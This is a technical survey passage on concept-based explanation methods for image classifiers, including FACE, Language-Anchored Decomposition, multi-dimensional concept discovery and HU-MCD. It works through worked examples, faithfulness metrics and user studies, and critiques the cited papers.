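A separate study with 73 people tested the sub-concepts. Participants looked for the odd one out among five crops, four of which shared a concept or sub-concept. Machine learning experts found it 70.2% of the time for concepts and 74.8% for sub-concepts, which was not a significant difference. Other participants found it 61.1% and 67.0% of the time, which was a significant difference. When participants had to match a crop to either its sub-concept or the parent concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about 75% of the time. Splitting a concept seems to make it modestly more coherent.

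### Which importance measures are optimal

In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues treat finding concepts and measuring their importance as separate problems. ACE, ICE and CRAFT all approximate the activations as coefficients times a dictionary, under different constraints. Once the dictionary exists, researchers can apply any attribution method designed for pixels to the coefficients instead.

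When the head is linear, many of these methods reduce to simple formulas. As before, cᵢ is concept i's coefficient times its weight for the class.

| Measure | Value for concept i |
|---|---|
| Occlusion (set the coefficient to zero) | cᵢ |
| Gradient × input | cᵢ |
| Integrated gradients from zero | cᵢ |
| RISE (average score under random masks) | b + ½(Σcⱼ + cᵢ) |
| Gradient alone, as in TCAV | the weight, without the coefficient |
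| Total Sobol index | cᵢ² / Σcⱼ² |

Fel and colleagues prove that the first four measures are optimal on three faithfulness tests. The deletion test removes concepts from the most important to the least, and the best ranking makes the class score fall fastest. Removing concept i lowers the score by exactly cᵢ, regardless of which concepts have already been removed, so the best n concepts to remove are those with the n largest contributions. The insertion test works the same way in reverse. The third test removes random groups of concepts and correlates the change in the score with each group's total importance. The correlation is 1 because the score changes by exactly the group's total contribution.

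RISE passes because it halves the differences between concepts and adds the same constant to each, which leaves their order unchanged. The Sobol index can fail. If three concepts contribute 6, −3 and 2, it ranks them in that order, so the second deletion would remove the −3 and raise the score. The gradient alone can also fail, because with a linear head it is the same for every picture.

The theorem applies only to the penultimate layer, with only a linear head after it. The output must be the class score, since probabilities depend nonlinearly on the scores of all classes, and removing a concept must mean setting its coefficient to zero. The tests also start from the reconstructed activation and not the original one, so they ignore the residual, and a poor dictionary can have an optimal ranking. Still, the theorem shows that, for a given dictionary and a linear head, there is no reason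 to use anything more complicated than ICE's contributions.

Two global measures can also be calculated from these local values. A concept's prevalence is how often it is the most important one in a picture, and its reliability is the network's accuracy on those pictures. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. A pile of round yellow objects was much less reliable, with an accuracy of only 40%.

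### FACE: matching the predictions as well

NMF treats all errors in the activations alike, even though some affect the prediction far more than others. In the toy classifier, an error of 1 in the second channel changes the zebra score by 2.2, while the same error in the third channel has no effect. *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) shows that this matters in practice. Replacing a ResNet-34's activations with CRAFT's reconstructions reduced its accuracy from 100% to 40% on pictures of trains that it had originally classified correctly.

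FACE therefore adds a penalty to the NMF objective:

½‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q).

A contains the activations of the crops, U the coefficients and W the directions. The vectors p and q are the class probabilities for the original and the reconstructed activation. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ pₖ log(pₖ/qₖ), which is zero when p and q are equal. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

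A result called Pinsker's inequality turns the divergence into a limit on the change in the probabilities:

Σ |pₖ − qₖ| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q)).

This holds for any reconstruction, and FACE is designed to make the right-hand side small. Bhusal and colleagues compared the methods on 10,000 images from ten ImageNet classes, with 25 concepts per class. The insertion score is the average accuracy as concepts are added back in order of importance, and the deletion score is the average drop in accuracy as they are removed. Higher is better for both.

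| Method | Activation error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |

FACE has the largest activation error but agrees best with the predictions. The guarantee is loose, because a divergence of 0.220 allows the probabilities to differ by a total of up to 0.66 on average, out of a maximum of 2.

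It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the penalty. When Bhusal and colleagues varied λ on ImageNet, the divergence was 0.302 for every value from 10⁻²⁵, practically no penalty, to 10⁻⁵, the value they used for ImageNet in a later test. Every larger value they tried made it worse. The starting point of the search had a much larger effect. For pictures of golf, replacing random starting values with FACE's standard ones lowered the divergence from 1.49 to 0.09 and raised the deletion score from 0.39 to 0.92. The evidence for the penalty is better on CelebA, a set of face photographs, where a λ of 10⁵ worked well. FACE reached a divergence of 0.021 there, compared with 0.110 for CRAFT.

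The methods can also disagree about the same network. For rabbits, CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the fur first. Bhusal and colleagues did not run a study with people, so it is unknown whether FACE's concepts are as recognisable as CRAFT's. Fitting one class with 1,500 pictures took about 31 seconds on an older graphics card, including the time to prepare the activations.

### Language-Anchored Decomposition: names before directions

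ICE, CRAFT and FACE find directions first and leave people to name them. Language-Anchored Decomposition (LAD), which Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, introduced, reverses the order. It has four steps:

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" for cats. A filter removes near-duplicates and descriptions that contain the class name.
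2. LAD draws a small red circle at each position of a grid on the picture. CLIP, a network trained to match pictures with text, scores how well each circled picture fits each description.
3. These scores become the coefficients. LAD keeps them fixed and fits only the directions, so that scores times directions reproduce the classifier's activations as closely as possible.
4. For a new picture, LAD keeps the directions and estimates new coefficients from the classifier's activations.

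With the coefficients fixed, the starting point no longer affects how good the fit is, because any minimum it reaches is the lowest possible. But the fourth step weakens the link to the names. A new heatmap for "pointy ears" shows where the activations resemble the direction fitted to that description, which may differ from the regions CLIP would match to it.

Akash and colleagues tested LAD on 500 ImageNet classes with a ResNet34 and on 364 scene classes from Places365 with a ResNet50.

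| Method | Insertion, ImageNet | Deletion, ImageNet | Insertion, scenes | Deletion, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAD | 0.973 | 0.902 | 0.972 | 0.880 |
| FACE | 0.952 | 0.939 | 0.925 | 0.919 |
| CRAFT | 0.918 | 0.808 | 0.868 | 0.828 |
| ICE | 0.907 | 0.545 | 0.887 | 0.631 |

LAD was best at insertion and FACE at deletion. When Akash and colleagues used ordinary NMF to learn the coefficients instead, the deletion score on ImageNet fell from 0.902 to 0.507. They conclude that language guides the fit toward directions that affect the classifier's output. A stronger test would fix the coefficients to maps for unrelated descriptions, to separate the effect of the words from the effect of using fixed maps.

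Results on medical images were mixed. On retinal photographs, LAD had a deletion score of 0.954, ahead of FACE at 0.863. LAD also led on skin lesions, but its score was only 0.418. The named concepts were mostly on the edge of the lesion, while dermatologists pay most attention to its interior. On a vision transformer, the deletion score was 0.02 and many heatmaps spread over the background. This is partly because the transformer's head takes its input from a separate summary token, which the deletions don't change.

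LAD fits the directions for a class in 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.5 for CRAFT and 2.6 for FACE on the same hardware. But LAD's first run also needs about 15 seconds for the descriptions and 6.5 seconds for the CLIP maps, so that run takes longer overall than CRAFT or FACE.

LAD's percentages for single pictures also need care. Akash and colleagues call them contributions, but they measure a concept's share of the reconstructed activation:

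share of concept k = ‖sₖ‖‖wₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖sⱼ‖‖wⱼ‖,

where sₖ contains the concept's coefficients in all regions and wₖ is its direction. The class weights do not appear. For photo A in the small example, the formula gives p₁ a share of 70% and the grass direction, p₂, a share of 30%, even though grass contributes nothing to the zebra score. Multiplying each average coefficient by its class weight, as ICE does, would give LAD's named concepts contributions in the stricter sense.

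## Splitting activations and classifier weights into concept subspaces

ICE's contributions add up to the score of a reconstructed activation, which leaves out the residual. Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD), by Vielhaben and colleagues, counts the residual as another part of the explanation, so the parts always add up to the network's own score. MCD also allows a concept to have many dimensions. It splits the class weights the same way as the activations, which gives a global explanation as well as local ones.

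### From directions to subspaces

CRP uses the strictest definition of a concept, identifying it with a single unit. PCA allows other directions, provided they are perpendicular, while TCAV and NMF don't require them to be perpendicular. MCD also allows subspaces of any dimension, at any angle to each other. Vielhaben and colleagues argue that nothing in training forces a network to represent related things, such as the parts of an animal, at right angles to each other.

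In the first section, stripes and brown spanned a plane that someone might call "coat". This plane contributes 13 to the score of the first zebra photograph, whether an analyst describes it by stripes and brown or by the first two channels. An analyst who uses the whole plane therefore doesn't have to choose between these two descriptions, a choice that can't be made from the exact totals of CRP and ICE.

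This loses detail, because the 13 no longer shows that brown counts against "zebra". In the extreme case, a single concept that spans the whole activation space would account for every score exactly without explaining any of them.

### Finding the subspaces

The user chooses some pictures, such as all the zebras in a dataset, and MCD collects the activations of their regions. It then looks for groups of activations that lie in the same subspace, even if they are far apart. For example, the activations (2, 0, 0) and (20, 0, 0) lie on the same line through the origin and could be a faint and a strong case of the same concept, but they are 18 apart. The activation (0, 0, 2) is only 2.8 from (2, 0, 0), so a method based on distance, such as k-means, would group those two instead.

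MCD uses sparse subspace clustering instead. Elhamifar and Vidal (2012), in *Sparse Subspace Clustering*, describe the method in three steps:

1. Write each activation aᵢ as a weighted sum of the others, aᵢ = Σ cᵢⱼaⱼ, with cᵢᵢ = 0. Among all the ways to do this, choose the one with the smallest Σ|cᵢⱼ|, which tends to make most of the coefficients zero.
2. Link every pair of activations with a strength of |cᵢⱼ| + |cⱼᵢ|.
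3. Divide the activations into groups with strong links inside each group and weak links between groups. This step is called spectral clustering.

The first step works because a point in a plane can generally be written as a weighted sum of only two other points from that plane, however many dimensions the whole space has. Using points from outside the plane would usually make the sum longer. In the example, (2, 0, 0) is 0.1 × (20, 0, 0), and (0, 0, 2) doesn't help. The user doesn't have to know the dimensions of the subspaces in advance.

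Vielhaben and colleagues use a later variant, elastic net subspace clustering, which tolerates noise and can handle more activations. They also remove outliers and then repeat the first step. They can choose the number of groups using the links or a target for weight completeness.

Each group contains only activations from particular pictures, so to get a concept that applies to new pictures, MCD runs PCA on each group and keeps the directions along which its activations vary most. A standard rule for estimating dimension determines how many to keep. The directions from one group form a basis for one concept, and concepts can have different numbers of dimensions.

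The concepts rarely span the whole activation space, so MCD adds their orthogonal complement, which contains every direction perpendicular to all the concepts. The part of an activation that lies in this subspace is its residual.

### Splitting an activation

With n concepts, MCD writes an activation a as

a = a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ + a⊥,

where each aₗ lies in the subspace of concept l and a⊥ is the residual. There is only one way to do this if the subspaces are independent, which means that no non-zero vector in one of them is a sum of vectors from the others. Suppose there were two different splits. Subtracting one from the other would give a set of differences, one in each subspace, that add up to zero. Any non-zero difference would then equal minus the sum of the rest, which independence rules out.

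The contributions follow at once. The class score is w·a + b, and the inner product of w with a sum is the sum of the inner products:

class score − b = w·a₁ + w·a₂ + … + w·aₙ + w·a⊥.

Each term is the contribution of one part. The calculation requires no further training or separate attribution method. Kůr and colleagues show that it is a special case of a more general result, because the parts add up exactly to the original activation and the head is linear. The sum would also be exact for ICE if its residual were included as a separate term, so the size of the residual matters more than whether the sum is exact.

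A small example shows how the split works when concepts overlap. Let concept 1 be the line through (1, 0, 0) and concept 2 the line through (1, 1, 0), so the residual direction is (0, 0, 1). The class weights are w = (2, −1, 1), and the bias is zero.

| | Part of (3, 2, 1) | Contribution | Part of (1, 3, 0) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | (1, 0, 0) | 2 | (−2, 0, 0) | −4 |
| Concept 2 | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | (3, 3, 0) | 3 |
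| Residual | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Sum | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | (1, 3, 0) | −1 |

Only concept 2 has a nonzero second entry, so its part of (3, 2, 1) must be (2, 2, 0). This leaves (1, 0, 1) to be split between concept 1 and the residual. Calculating the score directly gives 2 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as it should.

Concept 1 raises the score of the first activation by 2 and lowers that of the second by 4, even though neither activation has a negative entry. The second activation has so much of concept 2 that the split has to subtract some of concept 1. A statement such as "concept 1 supports this class" would therefore be right only for the first picture. This change of sign can't happen with ICE, because its coefficients are never negative and each concept has a fixed weight for the class.

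Even when the concepts are perpendicular, a concept's contribution can change sign if the concept has more than one dimension. The coat contributed 13 to the score of the first zebra photograph, but it would contribute 2 × 1 − 1 × 5 = −3 for an animal with a stripes value of 1 and a brown value of 5. Both pictures clearly show a coat, but the coats are of different kinds.

### Maps of presence and contribution

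The head averages the activations of all regions before it applies the weights. Because averaging and splitting are both linear, MCD can split each region's activation first and average the parts afterward. Suppose the picture with the activation (3, 2, 1) has two regions, with activations (5, 1, 2) and (1, 3, 0).

| | Region 1 | Region 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept 1 | 8 | −4 | 2 |
| Concept 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
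| Residual | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sum | 11 | −1 | 5 |

Each row is a small heatmap of one concept's contribution, and its average is the concept's contribution to the whole picture. The two concepts contribute equally overall, but concept 1 gives strong evidence for the class in one region and against it in the other. In a real network, Vielhaben and colleagues interpolate the maps to the size of the picture.

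A second kind of map shows where a concept is present. It uses the length of aₗ in each region and ignores the class weights, so it is never negative. To help people work out what a concept means, MCD shows the test pictures with the highest values on this map. However, a concept can be strongly present in a picture without affecting the prediction, which is the limitation that led Achtibat and colleagues to RelMax.

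Vielhaben and colleagues illustrate the method with a photograph of a police van. They found five concepts, which they tentatively describe as windows with livery, livery alone, blue lights, buildings and tyres. The first two contributed most of the score. The residual mainly covered the background and was the only part with a negative contribution.

### Splitting the weights

The class weights are a vector in the same space as the activations, so MCD can split them too:

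w = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ + w⊥.

The residual part, w⊥, is perpendicular to all the concepts. By Pythagoras' theorem, |w|² is therefore the squared length of w₁ + … + wₙ plus |w⊥|². Weight completeness is the first part's share of the total:

η = 1 − |w⊥|²/|w|².

In the example, w⊥ is (0, 0, 1) and |w|² is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so η = 5/6. Equivalently, η is the squared cosine of the angle between w and the space that the concepts span.

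Vielhaben and colleagues use the length of wₗ as the global importance of concept l. Once the concepts are fixed, this score depends only on the weights.

The lengths of the parts are hard to interpret because the parts for different concepts can partly cancel. In the example, the weights w split into w₁ = (3, 0, 0), w₂ = (−1, −1, 0) and w⊥ = (0, 0, 1). Here w₁ has length 3, which is longer than w itself (√6 ≈ 2.45). The squared lengths of w₁ and w₂ are 9 and 2, which add up to 11, but the two concepts together account for only 5 of the 6 units of |w|².

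If the concepts are perpendicular, nothing cancels and the squared shares |wₗ|²/|w|² add up to η. The paper incorrectly states this for the unsquared ratios |wₗ|/|w|. In the toy classifier, the squared shares of stripes, brown and grass add up to 1, but the unsquared ratios add up to 1.34.

For overlapping concepts, the paper gives limits on |w|² based on the angles between the subspaces. These limits also fail in the example. The two lines meet at 45°, which makes both limits 18, but |w|² is 6 because w₁ and w₂ are 135° apart. The angle between two lines determines the size of the overlap term but not its sign, so the angle and the lengths of w₁ and w₂ allow two values of |w|² here, 6 and 18.

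The local and global scores of one concept can even suggest opposite effects. Concept 2's contribution is its coefficient times w·(1, 1, 0), which is 1, so having more of the concept raises the class score. But the vector w₂ = (−1, −1, 0) points away from (1, 1, 0), which suggests that concept 2 lowers the score. They disagree because the two concepts overlap, so the contribution uses all of w, including the part that belongs to concept 1. Using the length |w₂| avoids the wrong sign, but only because a length doesn't show whether the concept raises or lowers the score.

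### What weight completeness leaves open

A high η doesn't limit the residual's contribution to a particular prediction. In the example, η is 5/6, but an activation of (0, 0, 4) gets its entire score of 4 from the residual. If the third channel were zero for every real picture, the two concepts would explain every score completely, and η would still be 5/6. Kůr and colleagues describe η as a geometric score and contrast it with errors measured over a distribution of inputs, which would differ between these two cases.

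In many classifiers, the predictions don't determine η. Most networks turn scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between the classes' scores. Suppose someone subtracts (0, 0, 1) from the weights of every class. Every class's score for a picture then changes by the same amount, so the probabilities stay the same. But w is now (2, −1, 0), which lies entirely within the two concepts, and η rises from 5/6 to 1. The residual's contribution to the score of (3, 2, 1) also disappears. Comparing two classes avoids this problem, because the difference between their weight vectors doesn't change.

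### A concept's share depends on the other concepts

If concept 1 is instead the line through (0, 1, 0) and concept 2 stays the same, the activation (3, 2, 1) splits into (0, −1, 0), (3, 3, 0) and a residual of (0, 0, 1), which contribute 1, 3 and 1.

| | Concept 1 is (1, 0, 0) | Concept 1 is (0, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Concept 2's contribution to (3, 2, 1) | 2 | 3 |
| Concept 2's contribution to (1, 3, 0) | 3 | 1 |
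| Length of w₂ | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| Total for (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| η | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Concept 2's contribution to the first activation rises from 2 to 3, and its contribution to the second falls from 3 to 1, even though the network, the activations and concept 2 itself are unchanged. Its global importance doubles. The maps of where it is present also change, because they use the same split. Because both pairs of concepts span the same plane, the total, η and the residual's contribution of 1 stay the same, so they can't be used to detect these changes.

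A statement about one concept therefore depends on the whole set of concepts. If another run of the clustering finds a slightly different companion concept, an analyst may get a different estimate of how much the wheels mattered. TCAV doesn't have this problem, because the slope along a concept vector is the same whichever other concepts the user tests.

The effect is strongest when two concepts are nearly parallel. With lines through (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0.1, 0), the activation (3, 2, 0) splits into (−17, 0, 0) and (20, 2, 0). The contributions are −34 and 38, which correctly sum to 4. An analyst who saw only these two contributions might conclude that two large pieces of evidence nearly cancelled, but their size comes almost entirely from the small angle between the lines.

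Making the concepts perpendicular prevents such cancellation but changes the concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues tried a variant that starts with the subspace with the highest η, then adds the others one at a time, turning each to be perpendicular to those already chosen. In the original example, this keeps (1, 0, 0) and turns (1, 1, 0) into (0, 1, 0). The contributions to (3, 2, 1) become 6 and −2, plus 1 for the residual. The first concept now includes everything it shared with the second, and what is left of the second counts against the class.

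### Three lines in a plane

Vielhaben and colleagues assume that the concepts are pairwise disjoint, meaning that any two of them meet only at zero, and report that this was always true in their experiments. Pairwise disjointness isn't enough to make the split unique. Elhamifar and Vidal give the standard counterexample of three different lines in one plane. Each pair meets only at zero, but the lines' dimensions add up to three while together they span only two, so they are not independent.

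Take the three lines that have already appeared, through (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The activation (3, 2, 0) has infinitely many splits, including these:

| Split | (1, 0, 0) | (0, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −2 | 0 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Each row shows the contributions with the same weights as before. The second concept counts against the class in A, is irrelevant in B and supports the class in C. All three explanations satisfy the completeness relation.

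The clustering step can produce clean clusters even when the split is ambiguous. Elhamifar and Vidal prove that, for noise-free data, their method always connects points correctly when the subspaces are independent, but it can also succeed when they are only disjoint, if the angles between them are large enough.

Independence is easy to check, because it holds exactly when the dimension of the space spanned by all the concepts together equals the sum of their separate dimensions. In these experiments, about five concepts with 44 dimensions each take up around 212 of the 2,048 dimensions in a ResNet50, so exact dependence would be a coincidence. Near-dependence is more likely, and it can produce very large contributions that cancel, as the nearly parallel lines show.

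### ACE and the concept deletion test

An exact sum can't show whether the concepts are good, so Vielhaben and colleagues tested the concepts by removing them from pictures. The test comes from *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ACE.

ACE finds concepts for one class at a time. It segments each picture three times, into about 15, 50 and 80 segments, to catch whole objects, parts and textures. It then enlarges every segment to the size of a normal picture, runs it through the network and groups the activations with k-means. After removing outliers, it treats each group as a concept and calculates its TCAV score. Ghorbani and colleagues used 50 pictures per class in their experiments on 100 ImageNet classes.

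The segments were easy to recognise. Thirty people picked the odd one out of six segments correctly 99% of the time, compared with 97% for concepts that people had labelled by hand. Surprisingly, ACE ranked the players' jerseys, rather than the ball, as the most important concept for "basketball". The researchers found a jersey in 48 of the 50 training pictures they inspected.

To check the ranking, Ghorbani and colleagues removed concepts from 1,000 pictures, starting with the most important. Removing the top five made the network misclassify more than 80% of the pictures it had got right. In another test, they scattered segments of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network still classified more than 80% of these collages correctly. This is good evidence that the segments matter, and that the network's classifications often depend little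 on how the parts fit together.

Vielhaben and colleagues object that ACE's segments come from a separate algorithm, so the network may not process them as units, and that enlarging and padding the segments produces pictures unlike the network's usual inputs. Their test used ten ImageNet classes and ResNet50v2, a ResNet50 trained with a newer procedure. They assigned each region of a picture to the concept most strongly present there and ranked the concepts by how much each contributed within its regions. They then removed the concepts one by one, filling each gap from its surroundings, and recorded how accuracy fell as the share of removed pixels grew.

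With PCA and the perpendicular variant of MCD, accuracy fell after the first concept and then stayed flat. In both methods, one concept covered most of the object and the others did almost nothing. Among the remaining methods, accuracy fell most steeply with MCD using sparse subspace clustering, ahead of ACE and MCD with k-means. In a picture of a golden retriever, MCD with sparse subspace clustering also separated the dog's head from its fur, which the two perpendicular methods did not.

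The ranking of the methods depends partly on judgement, not just on the curves. A steep fall in a curve is supposed to indicate good concepts, but the researchers reasonably discount it if a single concept causes it, because a concept that covers the whole object is no more informative than an ordinary heatmap. The comparison with ACE is also uneven, because MCD ranked concepts separately for each picture, whereas ACE has only one ranking for the whole class.

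Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, reject deletion tests altogether. They argue that nobody knows how to delete one concept completely without affecting others, and that the altered pictures may be so unusual that the network's response to them is little evidence of its normal behaviour. Filling gaps from the surroundings, as Vielhaben and colleagues do, makes the pictures less unusual than grey patches would, but doesn't remove the problem.

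### Few concepts, many dimensions

The second comparison counted how many concepts each method needs to reach η = 0.5 in ResNet50v2. The last column converts the paper's distance between concepts into a typical angle.

| Method | Concepts | Dimensions per concept | Angle between concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCD, sparse subspace clustering | 4.8 | 44.2 | 68° |
| MCD, perpendicular variant | 4.8 | 44.2 | 90° |
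| MCD, k-means | 2.7 | 74.7 | 48° |
| PCA | 146.7 | 1 | 90° |

The numbers are averages over the ten classes. The 30-fold reduction is useful because a person can look through five concepts but hardly through 147. The k-means version needed even fewer concepts, but they covered large parts of the picture and were hard to tell apart.

However, MCD uses more dimensions than PCA to describe the weights, with about 212 in total across its 4.8 concepts, compared with 147 for PCA. It groups them into fewer concepts, but this makes an explanation simpler only if each concept has one recognisable meaning. The paper labels the PCA row "ICE", but it has no results for NMF, the version of ICE that Zhang and colleagues preferred.

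A random subspace with 212 of 2,048 dimensions contains, on average, about a tenth of a vector's squared length. MCD's concepts contain half of the class weights' squared length and leave the other half in the residual, so they align with the weights far better than random subspaces of the same size.

Kumar and Ahuja tested how closely the concepts alone reproduce the network's probabilities. They set MCD's residual to zero, rebuilt the scores of all classes from five concepts per class and compared the resulting probabilities with the network's. Their error measure runs from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap. On a ResNet50 trained to recognise 101 kinds of object, the error was 0.43 for MCD, 0.63 for ICE and 0.88 for CRAFT. MCD still picked the same class as the network 99.4% of the time, so checking only the predicted class would miss large errors in the other probabilities.

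The test favours MCD over ICE in two ways. Five MCD concepts can have hundreds of dimensions in total, while five ICE concepts have five. Kumar and Ahuja also weighted ICE's concepts by their TCAV scores, although ICE uses the class weights to calculate contributions for single pictures. A sparse autoencoder, with an error of 0.20, and HU-MCD, with an error of 0.38, did better than all three. HU-MCD is a version of MCD that Grobrügge (2025) designed to be easier for people to understand, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*. As Kumar and Ahuja increased the number of concepts, both versions of MCD improved steadily and then levelled off, and they suggest using that point to choose the number of concepts.

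### Five concepts in three networks

Vielhaben and colleagues also used η to compare networks. They found five concepts for ImageNet's "beach wagon" class in the original ResNet50, ResNet50v2 and Swin-T, a transformer that, like the ResNets, averages its activations over the image.

| Network | Dimensions | η for "beach wagon" | Accuracy on the ten classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 2,048 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
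| ResNet50v2 | 2,048 | 0.49 | 0.84 |
| Swin-T | 768 | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The two ResNets differ only in their training, yet their values of η are much further apart than those of ResNet50 and Swin-T. Averaged over all ten classes, not just cars, 30 concepts in ResNet50v2 had a lower η than three in ResNet50. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that the newer training procedure produces a richer set of features, which a few concepts can't cover.

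That may be right, but η measures how well the concepts cover the class weights, and the concepts come from how pictures of one class vary. The weights also have to separate that class from 999 others. A low η could therefore mean that the newer network relies more on directions in which beach wagons differ from other classes but vary little among themselves. Measuring the residual's contribution to real pictures would help distinguish the two explanations.

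The pictures are also inconclusive. The paper first calls ResNet50's concepts, such as windows, wheels and street, narrower than those of the other two networks, but its summary calls them broad and ResNet50v2's narrow.

### Why the head must be linear

MCD can find subspaces at any layer and map where they are present, even in a network that has no classifier yet. To compute the contributions and η, it needs a layer with only linear operations after it, such as averaging and a final weighted sum.

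Suppose a head multiplies the values of two concepts, and a picture has the values 2 and 3. The output is 6. Removing either concept lowers it to 0, but adding either one alone to an empty activation leaves it at 0. The contributions could therefore be 6 and 6 or 0 and 0, and neither pair adds up to the output. The head also has no single weight vector to split, because the slope along one concept depends on the value of the other. Vielhaben and colleagues suggest approximating the rest of the network by a linear function around each input. The weights would then differ from picture to picture, so the global score would depend on the data.

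The restriction still allows ResNets, Inception networks and transformers such as Swin-T. For transformers that classify from a separate summary token, MCD can split the final score, but the parts don't correspond to regions of the image, so it can't produce heatmaps of contributions.

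## Whether people can recognise the concepts of a complete decomposition

MCD's contributions add up exactly, but a reader can use them only after working out what each concept stands for. Vielhaben and colleagues judged what the concepts stood for by looking at example pictures themselves. Grobrügge and colleagues tested MCD's concepts on other people, who often could not tell the concepts of one class apart. Their own method, HU-MCD (human-understandable MCD), keeps the subspaces and the residual but builds the concepts from outlined objects and object parts.

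### From segments to subspaces

HU-MCD finds the concepts of a class in four steps:

1. The Segment Anything Model (SAM), a network trained on outlines annotated by people, divides 400 training pictures of the class into segments. HU-MCD uses the finest division and drops segments that cover less than 1% of the picture.
2. The classifier processes each segment separately, with the rest of the picture masked, which gives one activation per segment.
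3. Sparse subspace clustering groups these activations. The number of groups is the average number of segments in a picture, and groups with more than 50 segments become concepts.
4. PCA turns each group into a subspace, as in MCD, and the remaining directions form the residual.

For the ten ImageNet classes that Vielhaben and colleagues used, Grobrügge and colleagues found 11 to 20 groups per class and a weight completeness of 0.65 to 0.79.

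The second step is difficult because a convolutional network needs a full rectangle of pixels as input. Filling the masked area with grey makes the picture unlike those the network was trained on. ResNets, for instance, tend to classify pictures with many small masked squares as mazes or crosswords. Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, avoid this by passing the mask through the network together with the picture. Before each convolution, they fill the cells just outside the segment with the average of their visible neighbours, so the mask doesn't create a sharp edge. An output cell counts as visible if at least one of its inputs was visible, and the final average covers only the visible cells. With this layer masking, a ResNet-50 stayed above 70% accuracy on ImageNet even with half of each picture removed in small squares.

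SAM outlines segments so tightly that a car tyre padded with its own colour could become a uniform dark patch with no visible shape. HU-MCD therefore changes the procedure by applying the first convolution to the whole picture and the mask only afterwards, which gives each segment a narrow strip of context. It also shrinks segments that cover more than a quarter of the picture, so that a background segment doesn't reveal the outline of the object in front of it.

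### Exact sums for each segment, but not for the picture

MCD runs the whole picture through the network once, and the class score is the average of the scores of the picture's regions. HU-MCD instead runs the network separately on each segment. Grobrügge and colleagues state the completeness relation for a single activation of the last layer and apply it to each segment, so the contributions add up to the score of that segment's own activation. The paper gives no formula that connects these scores to the score of the whole picture, and in general they won't match it.

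The two-region picture from the previous section shows why. Its regions scored 11 and −1, which average to the picture's score of 5. Suppose each region is a segment, and the activation of region 1 falls from (5, 1, 2) to (4, 1, 2) when region 2 is missing from the input. The activation of region 2 stays the same.

| | Region 1, within the picture | Region 1, on its own | Region 2, either way |
|---|---|---|---|
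| Concept 1 | 8 | 6 | −4 |
| Concept 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Residual | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Sum | 11 | 9 | −1 |

Every column adds up correctly, but the separate runs average 4 instead of 5. Adding them gives 8, because averaging over visible cells puts even a small segment's score on the scale of a whole picture. Weighting the segments by area would correct for their size but not for what the network computes from neighbouring segments together.

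A contribution in HU-MCD therefore describes the network's response to a cut-out wheel, not how much the wheel added to the score of the complete van. Averaging over many pictures doesn't solve this, so the local scores can't be added up to explain the class's average score. The global scores are unaffected because they come from the class weights, not from pictures. An analyst could recover an exact local sum by running the whole picture once and splitting its activation into HU-MCD's subspaces, but the heatmaps would then follow the coarse activation grid again instead of the outlines of objects.

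### Matching a region to a concept

Grobrügge and colleagues compared HU-MCD with MCD and ACE in an online study. As in the study of ICE by Zhang and colleagues, participants matched a highlighted region to one of five candidate concepts from the same class. They also marked the candidates they could recognise and described each of these in one or two words. Each of the 41 participants saw five of the ten classes and answered one question per method for each class, giving 205 answers per method.

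| | HU-MCD | ACE | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct matches | 70.24% | 42.93% | 31.22% |
| Recognisable concepts | 67.12% | 45.66% | 50.34% |
| Recognisable concepts with a unique description | 61.03% | 37.83% | 38.43% |
| Similarity of descriptions of the same concept | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Similarity of descriptions of different concepts | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.38 |

People recognised half of the MCD concepts but matched fewer than a third of the regions correctly. Grobrügge and colleagues explain that the MCD concepts of one class look very similar. Someone may recognise a police van in the examples for three concepts but not know which of the three a new picture belongs to. The descriptions support this. The last two rows compare them using word vectors, which are similar for words with related meanings. For MCD, descriptions of the same concept were hardly more similar (0.41) than descriptions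 of different concepts (0.38).

HU-MCD's lead over both other methods was statistically significant, but the accuracies are hard to compare with guessing. Participants could choose up to three of the five candidates, or none. Choosing one at random is right 20% of the time, and choosing three at random includes the right one 60% of the time. The paper doesn't explain how the researchers scored answers with more than one choice, so MCD's 31% may be no better than chance. The researchers also excluded anyone with an accuracy below 20%. This raises the averages but doesn't obviously favour one method, because every participant saw all three.

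The study also can't separate the effect of the concepts from the effect of how they were displayed. MCD's maps come from a coarse grid and look like blurry blocks, whereas HU-MCD shows clean outlines. Showing MCD's concepts with SAM's outlines would test whether the concepts themselves are the problem. The researchers also made MCD produce at least five concepts per class, which may have split some concepts it would otherwise have left whole.

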